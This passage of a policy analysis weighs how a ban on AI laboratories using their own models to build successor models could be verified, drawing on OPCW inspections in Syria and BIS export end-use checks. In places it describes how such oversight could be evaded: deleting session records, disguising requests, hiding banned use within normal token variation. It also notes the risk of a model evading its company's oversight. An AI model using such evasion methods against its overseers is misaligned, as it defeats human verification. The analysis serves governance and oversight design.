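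The visits mostly turn up paperwork problems. In 2024 the inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that a visit leaves open. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, 108 ended with a recommendation to add information to the declarations, and three more were at plants that should not have been on the list. Inspectors analysed samples on only six visits. Trade figures are worse. OPCW looked at 807 declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold and found discrepancies in 567, or 70 percent. Honest states can disagree this often even about the tonnage of a shipped chemical, so an inspector can't treat a mismatch in the books as proof of cheating.

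Routine inspections also cover much less than the ban does. They are limited to sites that a state has declared, and mostly to chemicals listed in the Convention's schedules. OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes the aim of this work as ensuring that scheduled chemicals are used only for permitted purposes. Chlorine is in no schedule, and it doesn't fall into the fourth category either, because it contains no carbon. A plant that makes only chlorine can produce thousands of tonnes a year without appearing in an industry declaration. In its analysis, the U.S. government stressed that the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, but it expected most states to look mainly at the schedules anyway.

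The treaty provides for challenge inspections to cover everything outside the routine programme. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state, declared or not, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Inspectors must get inside the site within 108 hours of reaching the country.

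No government is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW recorded no requests in 2024, although it trains its staff for them. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and helped to clear the suspect. It may also expect the accused government to request an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may deter some states from violations, but a power that nobody has used in nearly thirty years can't be counted on. A rule for AI laboratories would be safer if inspectors could start such a visit themselves, without waiting for a rival company or government to make an accusation.

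### How chlorine came to light in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, observers thought by 2016 that the programme had been eliminated under the OPCW's supervision. But investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Many of these attacks used chlorine.

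Even a perfect inspection of Syria's chlorine stocks could not have shown whether the country used chlorine as a weapon, because it also needed chlorine to treat its water. Evidence from the attacks settled the question. In January 2023 the OPCW's investigators reported on Douma, a town near Damascus where 43 people died on 7 April 2018. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine onto apartment buildings. Their evidence included samples from the site, witness statements, satellite images and calculations of how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. Syria had refused the investigators access, and the OPCW reports that it continued to do so throughout 2024.

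The investigators' latest report, in January 2026, came more than nine years after the attack it covers, on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. They concluded that a helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, a Syrian air force unit, had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder there, and that 35 people were injured. This method can also fail. In 2024 the OPCW reported on three other alleged attacks in Syria, all from 2017, and in each case found too little evidence to say whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon.

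Declarations and visits did less well. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues about gaps in Syria's declarations, and by March 2026 it had resolved seven. In one case, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah in November 2018. Their instruments could identify the chemical but not its purpose, and six years later they still had no explanation that would let them close the question.

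The breakthrough came when the Assad government fell in December 2024. Experts from the old weapons programme gave interviews, and the new authorities handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, announced that her teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

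Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the Syrian authorities to keep them where they were, but the cylinders were gone when inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026. Syrian officials said the next day that somebody had removed them on 24 December, reportedly to a scrapyard, where the inspectors found parts that might have come from them. An AI laboratory could remove evidence more quickly, since deleting a folder of session records takes less time than moving cylinders.

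### What counts as law enforcement?

The treaty permits law enforcement but doesn't define it. This causes little trouble with tear gas. Police may use it on a crowd at home, but Article I forbids armies to use riot control agents as a method of warfare. After an incident near the front line in Ukraine in September 2024, two laboratories working separately for the OPCW found CS, the common tear gas, in a grenade shell and in soil from a trench. Its use in a front-line trench is hard to explain as policing, though the chemical doesn't show who threw the grenade. In November 2026, Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents on the battlefield and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

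Drugs that make people unconscious caused a much longer dispute. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. It is unclear whether this counted as law enforcement. Freeing hostages from criminals in Russia's own capital sounds like police work, but the forces used a deadly chemical to do it.

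Supporters of a wide exemption can point out that paragraph 9 permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that riot control is only one part of it. The U.S. government, in its analysis, also accepts that states may use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, provided that the type fits the purpose. Supporters of a narrow exemption fear that a state could develop, stockpile and practise with knockout drugs, officially for police use, and later give them to its army. The types-and-quantities test doesn't resolve this dispute, because the two sides can disagree about whether the same drug fits the purpose.

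In December 2021, 19 years after the theatre siege, the treaty's members voted on the issue. Despite Russian opposition, they adopted the understanding that the aerosolised use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The practical case for this is strong, since nobody can control the dose each person breathes in, and an amount that puts a healthy adult to sleep may kill a child. The decision did not change the treaty's text or define law enforcement in general.

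The exemption for safety research would probably cause the same trouble in a rule for AI. Everyone would support it in principle, and then a laboratory would use it for something the drafters had not imagined. At Anthropic's recent pace of one frontier model every 48 days, a laboratory could build more than 140 models in 19 years, so an AI rule would need a body that can interpret it within weeks.

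### What an inspector may see

Companies would not have accepted inspections that gave their recipes to competitors, so the treaty provides for managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets irrelevant to compliance. During a challenge inspection, the inspected side may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to whether certain chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

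A separate annex covers how the information is handled afterwards. The OPCW classifies sensitive material in three grades, the strictest being "highly protected", and a Confidentiality Commission handles disputes over leaks. An OPCW address, reposted as *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), describes the policy as balancing enough disclosure to demonstrate compliance against the protection of states' sensitive information.

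In its report on 2024, the OPCW counts eight states that have declared chemical weapons but names only seven, because the other asked for its name to stay highly protected. Vignard, Kelle and colleagues (2002), in *Disarmament Forum*, had already named South Korea as one of the first four states to declare such stocks, and it is the only one of those four missing from the OPCW's list.

Some of these methods would work in an AI laboratory. An inspector could choose agent sessions at random and read them with customers' names blacked out. She could also run an agreed search and receive only a yes or no, much like testing a sample for one chemical. But logging off the computers, a modest precaution in a chemical plant, would hide nearly all the evidence in an AI laboratory.

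The laboratory's secrets are also harder to separate from the evidence. A chemical company can usually hide the recipe for its catalyst while letting an inspector swab the pipes for sarin. But if an engineer has used the model to improve how the next one learns, the transcript that proves the breach also contains the new training method, which may be the laboratory's most valuable secret. Redacting the method would hide what the model did, so somebody has to read the transcript unredacted. The laboratory would have to trust that person with its secrets, which is one argument for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with standing access inside the company.

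### The same clause for an AI model

A drafter could copy the structure of Article II like this: "Any use of the model by the laboratory is a breach, except where intended for customer service, administration, product engineering, approved safety work or other purposes that do not develop general-purpose AI models, as long as the computing time, the tokens and the staff access are consistent with such purposes." Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and companies already count them to bill their customers.

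Unlike a list of forbidden tasks, a ban on a purpose covers a new way for a model to improve its successor as soon as somebody invents it, just as the treaty covers a new poison. The laboratory also has to state the purpose of its use of the model, and the inspector can compare that purpose with the usage figures.

The comparison works well when the stated work needs few tokens. Suppose a legal department of 30 people says it uses the model to draft contracts, and the meter shows six billion tokens a day, or 200 million per person. At about 15,000 tokens for a long contract, each person would be drafting over 13,000 contracts a day. Checking who has access can also expose a false claim. If half the accounts in the payroll group belong to people who used to train models, someone should ask why they are in that group.

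Product engineering is different because permitted use is so high there. Suppose 400 product engineers each use ten million tokens a day through agent sessions, or four billion in total, and that the total varies by 10 percent from day to day. If 20 people on the training team secretly use the model just as heavily, they add 200 million tokens a day, or 5 percent, which is well within the normal variation. An inspector with several months of figures could average out the daily changes. But engineers also keep finding new uses for a model, so a lasting rise of 5 percent would prove very little, and those 20 people would have had the model's full help in developing its successor.

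The model is therefore much more like chlorine than sarin. One tonne is a meaningful limit on Schedule 1 chemicals because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for more. In an AI laboratory, an inspector would expect to see heavy internal use even if everyone obeyed the rule. A low limit would take the model away from people who build the phone app as well as from those who build the next model.

Types are an even bigger problem than quantities. A laboratory can identify sarin in a swab by its molecular structure, but a model has no separate forbidden form, because the payroll office and the training team use the same parameters. Measuring computing time more accurately, perhaps with instruments on the chips, wouldn't by itself show an inspector which of the two was using the model.

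The drafter could instead make a schedule of things around the model, such as the next model's training code, data, and checkpoints (copies saved during training). A payroll clerk has no reason to open any of these, so an agent session that opens one needs an explanation, much as a bottle of sarin does. This is probably the most useful idea to take from the treaty. The schedule would still miss disguised requests, such as the question about sorting a list, and the inspector could apply it only if the laboratory kept honest records of what each session opened.

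A breach would also be much harder to notice than a chemical attack. In Syria the best evidence came from wounded people, cylinders lying in buildings, and witnesses whom the government could not silence. When a researcher uses a model to improve its successor, nobody outside the laboratory is immediately hurt. Outsiders may notice that the next model is better or arrives earlier than they expected, but new ideas or more chips could explain that equally well. Syria also had documents and people who had worked on the programme, as an AI laboratory does, but the OPCW got access to most of them only after the government had fallen.

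## What do export-control end-use checks establish in practice?

An American official who visits a foreign company to check on an exported machine can usually establish that the machine is there and seems to be doing permitted work that day. She learns much less about how the company used it before the visit or will use it afterwards. Companies still have a reason to comply, because the US government can refuse their next order.

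The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these end-use checks. It controls goods such as machine tools, thermal cameras and computers, which are called dual-use because they have both civilian and military uses. These goods are a closer parallel to an AI model than nerve gas is, because the buyer is allowed to keep them and use them every day for most purposes.

### How the rules restrict a use

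BIS can attach conditions to an export licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, counted 54 standard conditions, and officials could write others for a particular item. One standard condition forbade connecting the item to a wide-area network without permission. A licence for a chemical might allow only the manufacture of medicines, and a licence for chipmaking equipment might limit how fine the circuits could be. The limit on circuits is easier to check than the limit to medicines because it restricts something an engineer can measure rather than the purpose of use.

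The exporter also has to say who will use the item and for what. The buyer may have to sign a statement too. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* makes the certifications on BIS forms part of the export regulations. For some exports to China, BIS guidance archived in 2004 called for an end-user certificate from the Chinese government, or a BIS form if the buyer was not a Chinese legal entity. A signed statement doesn't prove how the item is used, but it gives the inspector a specific claim to check.

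Some rules depend on what the exporter knows. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for many chips and computers if the exporter knows that they will help to build, run or maintain a supercomputer in China or certain other countries. This can apply even to a chip that the exporter could otherwise sell without a licence.

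The definition of "knowledge" quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement includes "reason to know" as well as certainty. It also includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard of the facts. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by not asking why a company that claims to sell office furniture wants 2,000 processors. BIS can also tell an exporter directly that a particular sale needs a licence, but the general rule applies even without such a notice.

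In May 2025 BIS applied this approach to AI. According to the National Law Review, exporters may need a licence if they know, or have reason to know, that a buyer will use advanced chips to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and certain other countries. So an American rule already takes into account why someone trains a model, though it doesn't cover an American laboratory's ordinary research.

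Whoever drafts a laboratory's ban could borrow the knowledge standard from export controls. Under that standard, a manager who gave the training team 50 accounts and never asked what they were for would have reason to know of a breach, even if she had never read a transcript. She could not use her failure to look as an excuse, but an inspector would still have to find the facts she ignored.

### From the shipping records to the rating

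Suppose an American company sells a powerful server to an engineering firm in Hong Kong, which says it will use it to design bridges. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has doubts before it decides on the licence, it can order a pre-licence check of whether the firm is genuine. After the server arrives, BIS can order a post-shipment verification. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how these checks work and reviews those related to Russia and Belarus.

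A specialist picks the shipment to check by searching shipping records, licences and intelligence reports. The auditors found that specialists searched millions of records largely by hand. A senior BIS official compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack. The specialists also used different methods. One searched for shipments 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years.

BIS then notifies the firm, the local government or both, and arranges a visit, so a firm that is misusing the server may have time to stop. The visitor is usually an export control officer posted abroad. BIS had 11 of these officers in the period under audit. Under the guidelines GAO describes, visiting officials were to establish whether the goods were there, whether the company could account for the whole shipment, whether the use matched the licence, whether anything looked improper and whether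 the answers were evasive. At the bridge firm, the officer might compare the server's serial number with the shipping papers, take photographs and ask an engineer to show her a current project.

She writes a report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor at BIS makes the final decision. The table gives the three ratings and the results of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

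| Rating | Meaning | What should happen next | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The firm is using the item as the licence and rules allow | Nothing | 544 |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of misuse, diversion or another breach | BIS puts the firm on its internal Watch List and opens an investigative lead | 38 |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | BIS puts the firm on the Watch List and may add it to the public Unverified List | 94 |

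The rating is favourable if the officer finds the server being used to design bridges, and unfavourable if the firm has passed it to a missile institute. If the office is empty and nobody answers the telephone, the rating is unverified, because she can't tell where the server went.

BIS argued that the checks were effective because almost 20 percent did not have a favourable result. But 94 of those 132 results were unverified, meaning that officials could not rule out misuse but had not found it. The 20 percent also can't be used to estimate how common misuse is, because the specialists were looking for risky shipments.

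BIS often failed to follow up on its checks. It had no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. When the auditors asked, BIS had not put the firms from 34 of the 94 unverified checks on the Watch List. It then added the firms from 19 of those checks but not from the other 15. Only eight of the 94 checks had led to a listing on the Unverified List. BIS added one firm to the Watch List 706 days after closing its check. Another company had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

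The auditors also examined the files for 157 checks, and 111 lacked supporting documents in BIS's main database. Staff later found documents for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't even find the report of the visit. Without these documents, a supervisor can do little more than accept the officer's opinion.

### The June 2026 audit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published a second audit, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, on 23 June 2026. It covers 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong that BIS approved in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Over the same period, the United States made 9,349,553 exports there, or about 14,600 for every verification.

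The total in that ratio includes exports that needed no licence, so the ratio doesn't measure how often BIS checks controlled goods. In its reply to the May audit, BIS pointed out that most American exports fall outside its authority, and that others, such as farm products, rarely justify a visit. BIS must therefore check a higher share of risky shipments, but the audit doesn't give a figure.

The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open in the database. Officials had never carried out 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million in total. The other 76 had missed the deadlines for closing. A specialist should send a favourable result to a supervisor within 10 days of receiving it, and any other result within five days. Officers had completed most of these 76 checks, but specialists had not rated them or passed them on. Half had been open for more than a year, and eight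 of those for two years or more.

Because of the delays, BIS had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the Watch List in 13 of the 76 cases, and in five it had not started the preliminary investigation that its own guidance required. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the database can't send reminders. BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the overall finding, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. The auditors acknowledged this but replied that the checks are BIS's main way of confirming that buyers use exported goods as intended.

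BIS carried out the great majority of the visits it approved, so the bigger failure came after the visits. An inspectorate for AI laboratories could easily repeat that failure. If a suspicious session waits a year for a supervisor to review it, the laboratory may already have replaced the model that the session helped to build.

GAO's older review used a better measure, comparing the number of checks with the number of licences. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for "countries of concern", a group that included China, India and Russia, and completed 428 post-shipment checks on them, or about 6 percent. It rated 82 percent of the checks favourable.

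Some of the favourable ratings established very little. In 62 cases the official gave a favourable rating without seeing the item. On 104 visits, officials went to the importer's office instead of the place where the goods were in use, and they rated 57 of those visits favourable. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras to show to customers. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere, so the agents relied on what the company told them and rated the check favourable.

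Many buyers did not know the rules either. Only five of the 25 companies that GAO visited or spoke with had a copy of their licence conditions. Nine said American officials had never asked about the conditions or tried to check them. One Indian company, when asked for its conditions, gave GAO the sales contract. A laboratory's staff would be easier to reach than a buyer's customers on another continent, but they would still need to know which uses the rule forbids.

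### What can a visitor see?

A visit works best when a machine's design limits what it can be used for. In February 2003, the Commerce Department sent engineers from its own staff and the Defense Department to examine chipmaking equipment in China. After a day's training on the tools, they inspected them and concluded that the company had complied with the licence, according to GAO. People who understand a specialised machine can tell a lot about how its owner uses it from the way it is set up and what it makes.

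The server in Hong Kong is much harder to judge. The officer can confirm the serial number and watch an engineer calculate the load on a bridge. But the firm could have simulated a missile's flight the night before and deleted the files, and it could do so again after she leaves. Someone in another city could also be using the server over a network, and she wouldn't notice by looking at it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's quantity test would not help, because designing bridges is a legitimate reason to use a server heavily.

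The agents who made such visits seem to have found computers fairly easy to check. GAO surveyed them, and 26 replied. About two-thirds said compliance was easy to assess for digital computers, while about three-quarters gave less confident answers for toxic chemicals and for information systems, including software. This may be because many conditions on computers concern their location or connections, which a visitor can inspect. The survey measured the agents' confidence but did not test whether their assessments were right.

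Congress once tried to close this gap with a law from the 1990s. The law requires a post-shipment check on each computer above a set speed that is exported to a group of countries called Computer Tier 3, according to PolicyRisk's *Post-shipment Verification of Export of High Performance Computers*. The threshold was 2 billion theoretical operations per second, which an ordinary phone now far exceeds. The Commerce Department must also send Congress a yearly list of these exports, with each computer's intended use and the result of its check.

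Under such a law, an exporter can't count on escaping a visit, but each visit shows only what a visitor can see. eCFR's *High performance computers*, the current regulation, requires the exporter to report the buyer's name and address, the shipping details, and the computer's model number, serial number and speed, but not what the buyer runs on the computer.

An end-use check would establish even less in an AI laboratory. Finding an exported server at the wrong address is strong evidence of a breach, but a laboratory may lawfully hold its model and run it in its own data centre, so neither the model's presence nor its location indicates a breach. The inspector can see only how the model appears to be used that day, and staff who know she is coming can give it permitted work while she is there.

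### Why firms cooperate

Despite these limits, a firm that wants more American goods has reason to let the officer in. BIS screens new licence applications against the Watch List and sets conditions on exports to anyone on the Unverified List. The harshest measure is the Entity List, which restricts a firm's access to American exports. By the time of the May audit, BIS had added more than 815 entities to it for supporting Russia's war effort.

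The unverified rating is especially useful because BIS can act without proving misuse. If the Hong Kong firm refuses to show the server, the refusal is enough to make the firm's next purchase harder, and the officer doesn't have to find out what the server was doing.

The threat is weaker than it sounds. In 2004 GAO found that firms with unfavourable checks could still get licences, and Commerce officials said that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with such a check. The Watch List was secret, so other suppliers would not have known that a firm was on it. The threat also has little effect on a firm that already has all the machines it needs or can buy them elsewhere.

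### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict who could use an AI laboratory's models, but not what they could use them for. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that arrived on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. The letter required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

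Lutnick's letter to Anthropic allowed foreign access to the company's models only with an individual licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the legal basis is odd, because the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence end uses but didn't identify any such use of the models, and it applied to foreigners from every country.

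Under those terms, an American researcher at Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 to write training code for its successor, while a French colleague on a temporary visa would have needed a licence to use it even for checking the payroll. An end-use restriction on AI development would bar the researcher from using the model to write that code, but would let the colleague check the payroll with it without a licence.

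The restrictions did not last long. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

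Export law is a poor basis for a rule on internal use. According to Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that letting someone query a model counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's parameters. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. One litigant made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. Even if the government won, an American who uses a model at an American laboratory sends nothing abroad and gives nothing to a foreigner, so export law would still not cover most of the conduct that an end-use restriction is meant to stop.

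### What could replace the next shipment?

A laboratory that built its own model already has it, so no supplier can withhold the model after a failed inspection. The government would have to withhold something else that the laboratory needs.

Chips are the nearest equivalent. Laboratories keep buying or renting more of them, and a law could make new supplies depend on a satisfactory inspection. But a laboratory that failed would still have its existing chips, and could go on using them to break the ban for months before the shortage affected its work.

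A government could also refuse permission to sell the next model. The June directive suggests that a company would respond quickly, since Anthropic accepted new commitments within three weeks of its customers losing access. In its statement, Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the legal process is fair and transparent. But the directive interrupted a service that the company said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Officials might hesitate to do that again over missing records, especially if government departments relied on the same model. A ban on sales would also matter less to a laboratory that wanted to keep its next model for its own research.

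The best substitute is probably permission to train the next model. A laboratory that broke the rule would do so to get a better successor sooner, so delaying the successor would take away what it hoped to gain. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues already requires approval for large training runs, and an end-use inspection could become one condition of that approval. This would require a new law and inspectors who could tell whether the laboratory had started training without approval.

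Fines and penalties for individual managers would not depend on future permission, but they usually require proof of a breach, which is the hardest thing for an inspector to get. Withholding approval could work more like the unverified rating. If a laboratory could not produce its records for three weeks in March, it could not start its next training run until it had explained the gap, even if nobody could show what the model had done. Such a rule would sometimes delay an honest laboratory with a broken logging system. But if missing records had no consequences, a laboratory that had broken the ban would have a reason to delete them.

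## What records does internal use leave, and who can read them?

An AI agent leaves a fuller record of its work than a human researcher does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the agent's logs make its work easier to audit than the same work by a person, and that people would not accept such continuous monitoring. Nearly all of these records belong to the laboratory, which decides what to keep and what to show an inspector checking a ban on AI development.

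### One task and its traces

Suppose a researcher on the training team suspects that the next model's training data contains too many copies of the same web pages. On Tuesday afternoon she asks an agent to remove the duplicates and test whether this makes a small test model better at maths. The agent reads the data-cleaning code, changes 40 lines and starts two training runs, one with the duplicates and one without, on 64 chips in all. Six hours later it compares the scores and writes a summary. On Friday she adds a paragraph about the result to her team's weekly report.

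This is plainly a breach of a full ban, and it leaves at least seven traces. Each laboratory decides how long to keep its records, so the periods in the table are only plausible ranges.

| Trace | Who holds it | How long it might last | What it shows about purpose | How it could be incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Security staff | Months to years | Who opened the session, and her team | A session that another program started may have no login of its own |
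| Prompt | Staff who run the agent platform | As long as the transcript | The task in her own words | She may describe only part of the task |
| Transcript | Staff who run the agent platform | Weeks to months, because it is bulky | Files opened, commands run, results read | Some tools may not log what they do |
| Code change | Engineers, in the code's history | Years | What changed, and in which model's code | It may name her as the only author |
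| Experiment job | Staff who run the chips | Months | The data, the model and the number of chips | The job's label may be vague or wrong |
| Computing bill | Accountants, and the cloud company if the chips are rented | Years | Which team's budget paid | One total covers thousands of tasks |
| Weekly report | Her team | Years, if anyone files it | Why she wanted the result | She may leave out the agent |

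The transcript is the best single record because someone who knows machine learning could read it in a few minutes and identify the task. The job record supports it, since two training runs on 64 chips are hard to disguise as payroll work. Chan and colleagues suggest that one classifier could tag the jobs on a computing cluster while another tags the agents' logs. An inspector could then examine any session tagged as customer support that had started a job tagged as training.

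The code change lasts longer but may not show that an AI model was involved. Chan and colleagues mention a standard that Cursor, a code-editor company, has proposed for labelling AI-generated code. They expect most work to be partly human and partly AI, so a laboratory might need to label individual lines. A clause that defines banned use by where the output goes depends heavily on such labels.

The bill is the least informative record. At an assumed three dollars per chip-hour, the two runs cost $1,152, which nobody would notice in a monthly bill of several hundred million. The weekly report is the only record that includes her reasons, but it would also be the easiest to adapt to a ban, because a sentence like "We removed the duplicates and maths scores rose" is true whether or not an agent did the work.

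### Laboratories already sort their own use

Anthropic has already done some of the sorting needed to separate AI development from everything else its models do, a task that a laboratory could object is impractical. On 17 September 2026 it published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The agent that removed the duplicate pages was probably working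 at AL4.

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the August work was at AL5, but more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, so a full ban would have forbidden at least that share of Anthropic's AI development as it was done that month. A rule requiring human direction might forbid the 26 percent that Claude led, or none of it, depending on whether supervising a task counts as directing it.

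The figures are rough. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The difference between "large portions" of a task and "most" of it is also small. Over 64 percent of the work was rated AL3, so a slightly more generous grader could have changed the headline figure substantially. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish similar figures using a public method, and this would at least make differences in grading easier to spot.

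Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI development computing went to safety work. In the week of 13 to 20 July, the share was about 6 percent overall and about 12 percent of the part driven by AI, Mint reports. Business Today adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. By these estimates, a ban that exempted all safety work would still have forbidden roughly 88 percent of the company's AI-driven development computing that week.

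Anthropic's better-known figure, the share of its merged code that Claude writes, is less useful here because it mixes code for training models with code for the phone app. If researchers stopped using Claude for training code and product engineers used it more, the share might hardly change. Reports of the figure also differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and a headline in The Decoder giving over 90 percent cover the same announcement. The company wrote of a "large majority" in its August risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

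Asking the staff works worst of all. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about how they used Claude. This is a reasonable way to learn what kinds of work they give it, but their estimates of how much it helps are less reliable. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, users of the newest internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, treated the polls as very weak evidence. Individual productivity and the company's rate of progress are different measures, but the sixfold gap between these figures is still a reason not to check a ban by questionnaire.

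### Which numbers would change if the use stopped?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI development and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics were not designed to check whether a ban is kept, and several would not help an inspector do so. For example, a model's score on a test of research skills is the same whether or not anyone uses the model for research.

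The table covers seven metrics that should change if a laboratory suddenly stopped using AI for any AI development. The last column draws partly on the limitations that Chan and colleagues list.

| Metric | Likely change | How soon | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less prompting and checking of AI, more coding | Days | A new project |
| Computing used for internal inference | Falls | Days | A more efficient model |
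| AI's part in major research decisions | Falls to nothing | At the next decision | Staff understate AI's role |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | Loses the right to start training runs | At once | The list may not match practice |
| Number of researchers | Rises | Months | New funding |
| Computing's share of research spending | Probably falls a little | Months | Smaller training runs |
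| Yearly gains in computing efficiency | Shrink | Months to a year | A run of bad ideas |

The first two rows are the most promising, because software could collect both and the change would come quickly. Chan and colleagues suggest a program that monitors a researcher's screen and records whether she is writing code, reading results or checking an agent's work. They accept that this raises privacy concerns. The program would also miss anything she does away from the screen.

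Computing figures are less intrusive, but they can miss a small violation. Suppose internal inference uses 10 percent of a laboratory's chips, 7 percent for AI development and 3 percent for everything else. If the laboratory obeyed the ban, an inspector would see the total fall to 3 percent. If a twentieth of the banned work continued, the total would be 3.35 percent, and the inspector couldn't tell from that figure whether the extra came from banned work or a new permitted use.

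Charnock and colleagues list questions about internal use: what kinds of tasks the models do, whether they run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Under a ban, the answer about tasks could no longer include "AI R&D" or "training data generation". They also ask what share of internal inference goes to models that do privileged tasks. This share is a poor way to check a ban on one use of a model, because it includes everything the model does. If payroll and the training team use the same model, all its payroll work counts too, and the share stays high until the training team completely stops using the model for forbidden work.

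The laboratory's progress would also slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from using AI, and that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, or 40 percent slower than now. METR's range for the current pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which gives a loss of about 18 to 53 percent if AI's share of the increase is held at 80 percent.

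This leaves out any help the company had from AI before October 2025, so the loss could be larger. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. An inspector would need test scores from several models to see the slowdown, and the ban might expire before then.

### What must a laboratory report by law?

California, New York and the European Union require some companies to report on internal use, but mainly about the dangers it poses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules as they stood in January 2026.

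California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. They must send the state a confidential summary of those assessments every quarter. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to the legal news service Mondaq, imposes nearly the same duties but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It also requires developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years.

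A regulator would not learn from any of this about the session that removed duplicate web pages. Removing them poses no obvious catastrophic risk, so the laboratory has no reason to mention the session in its summary. Even if agents did all of a company's AI development, the company could still truthfully report in its summary that the assessed risk was low.

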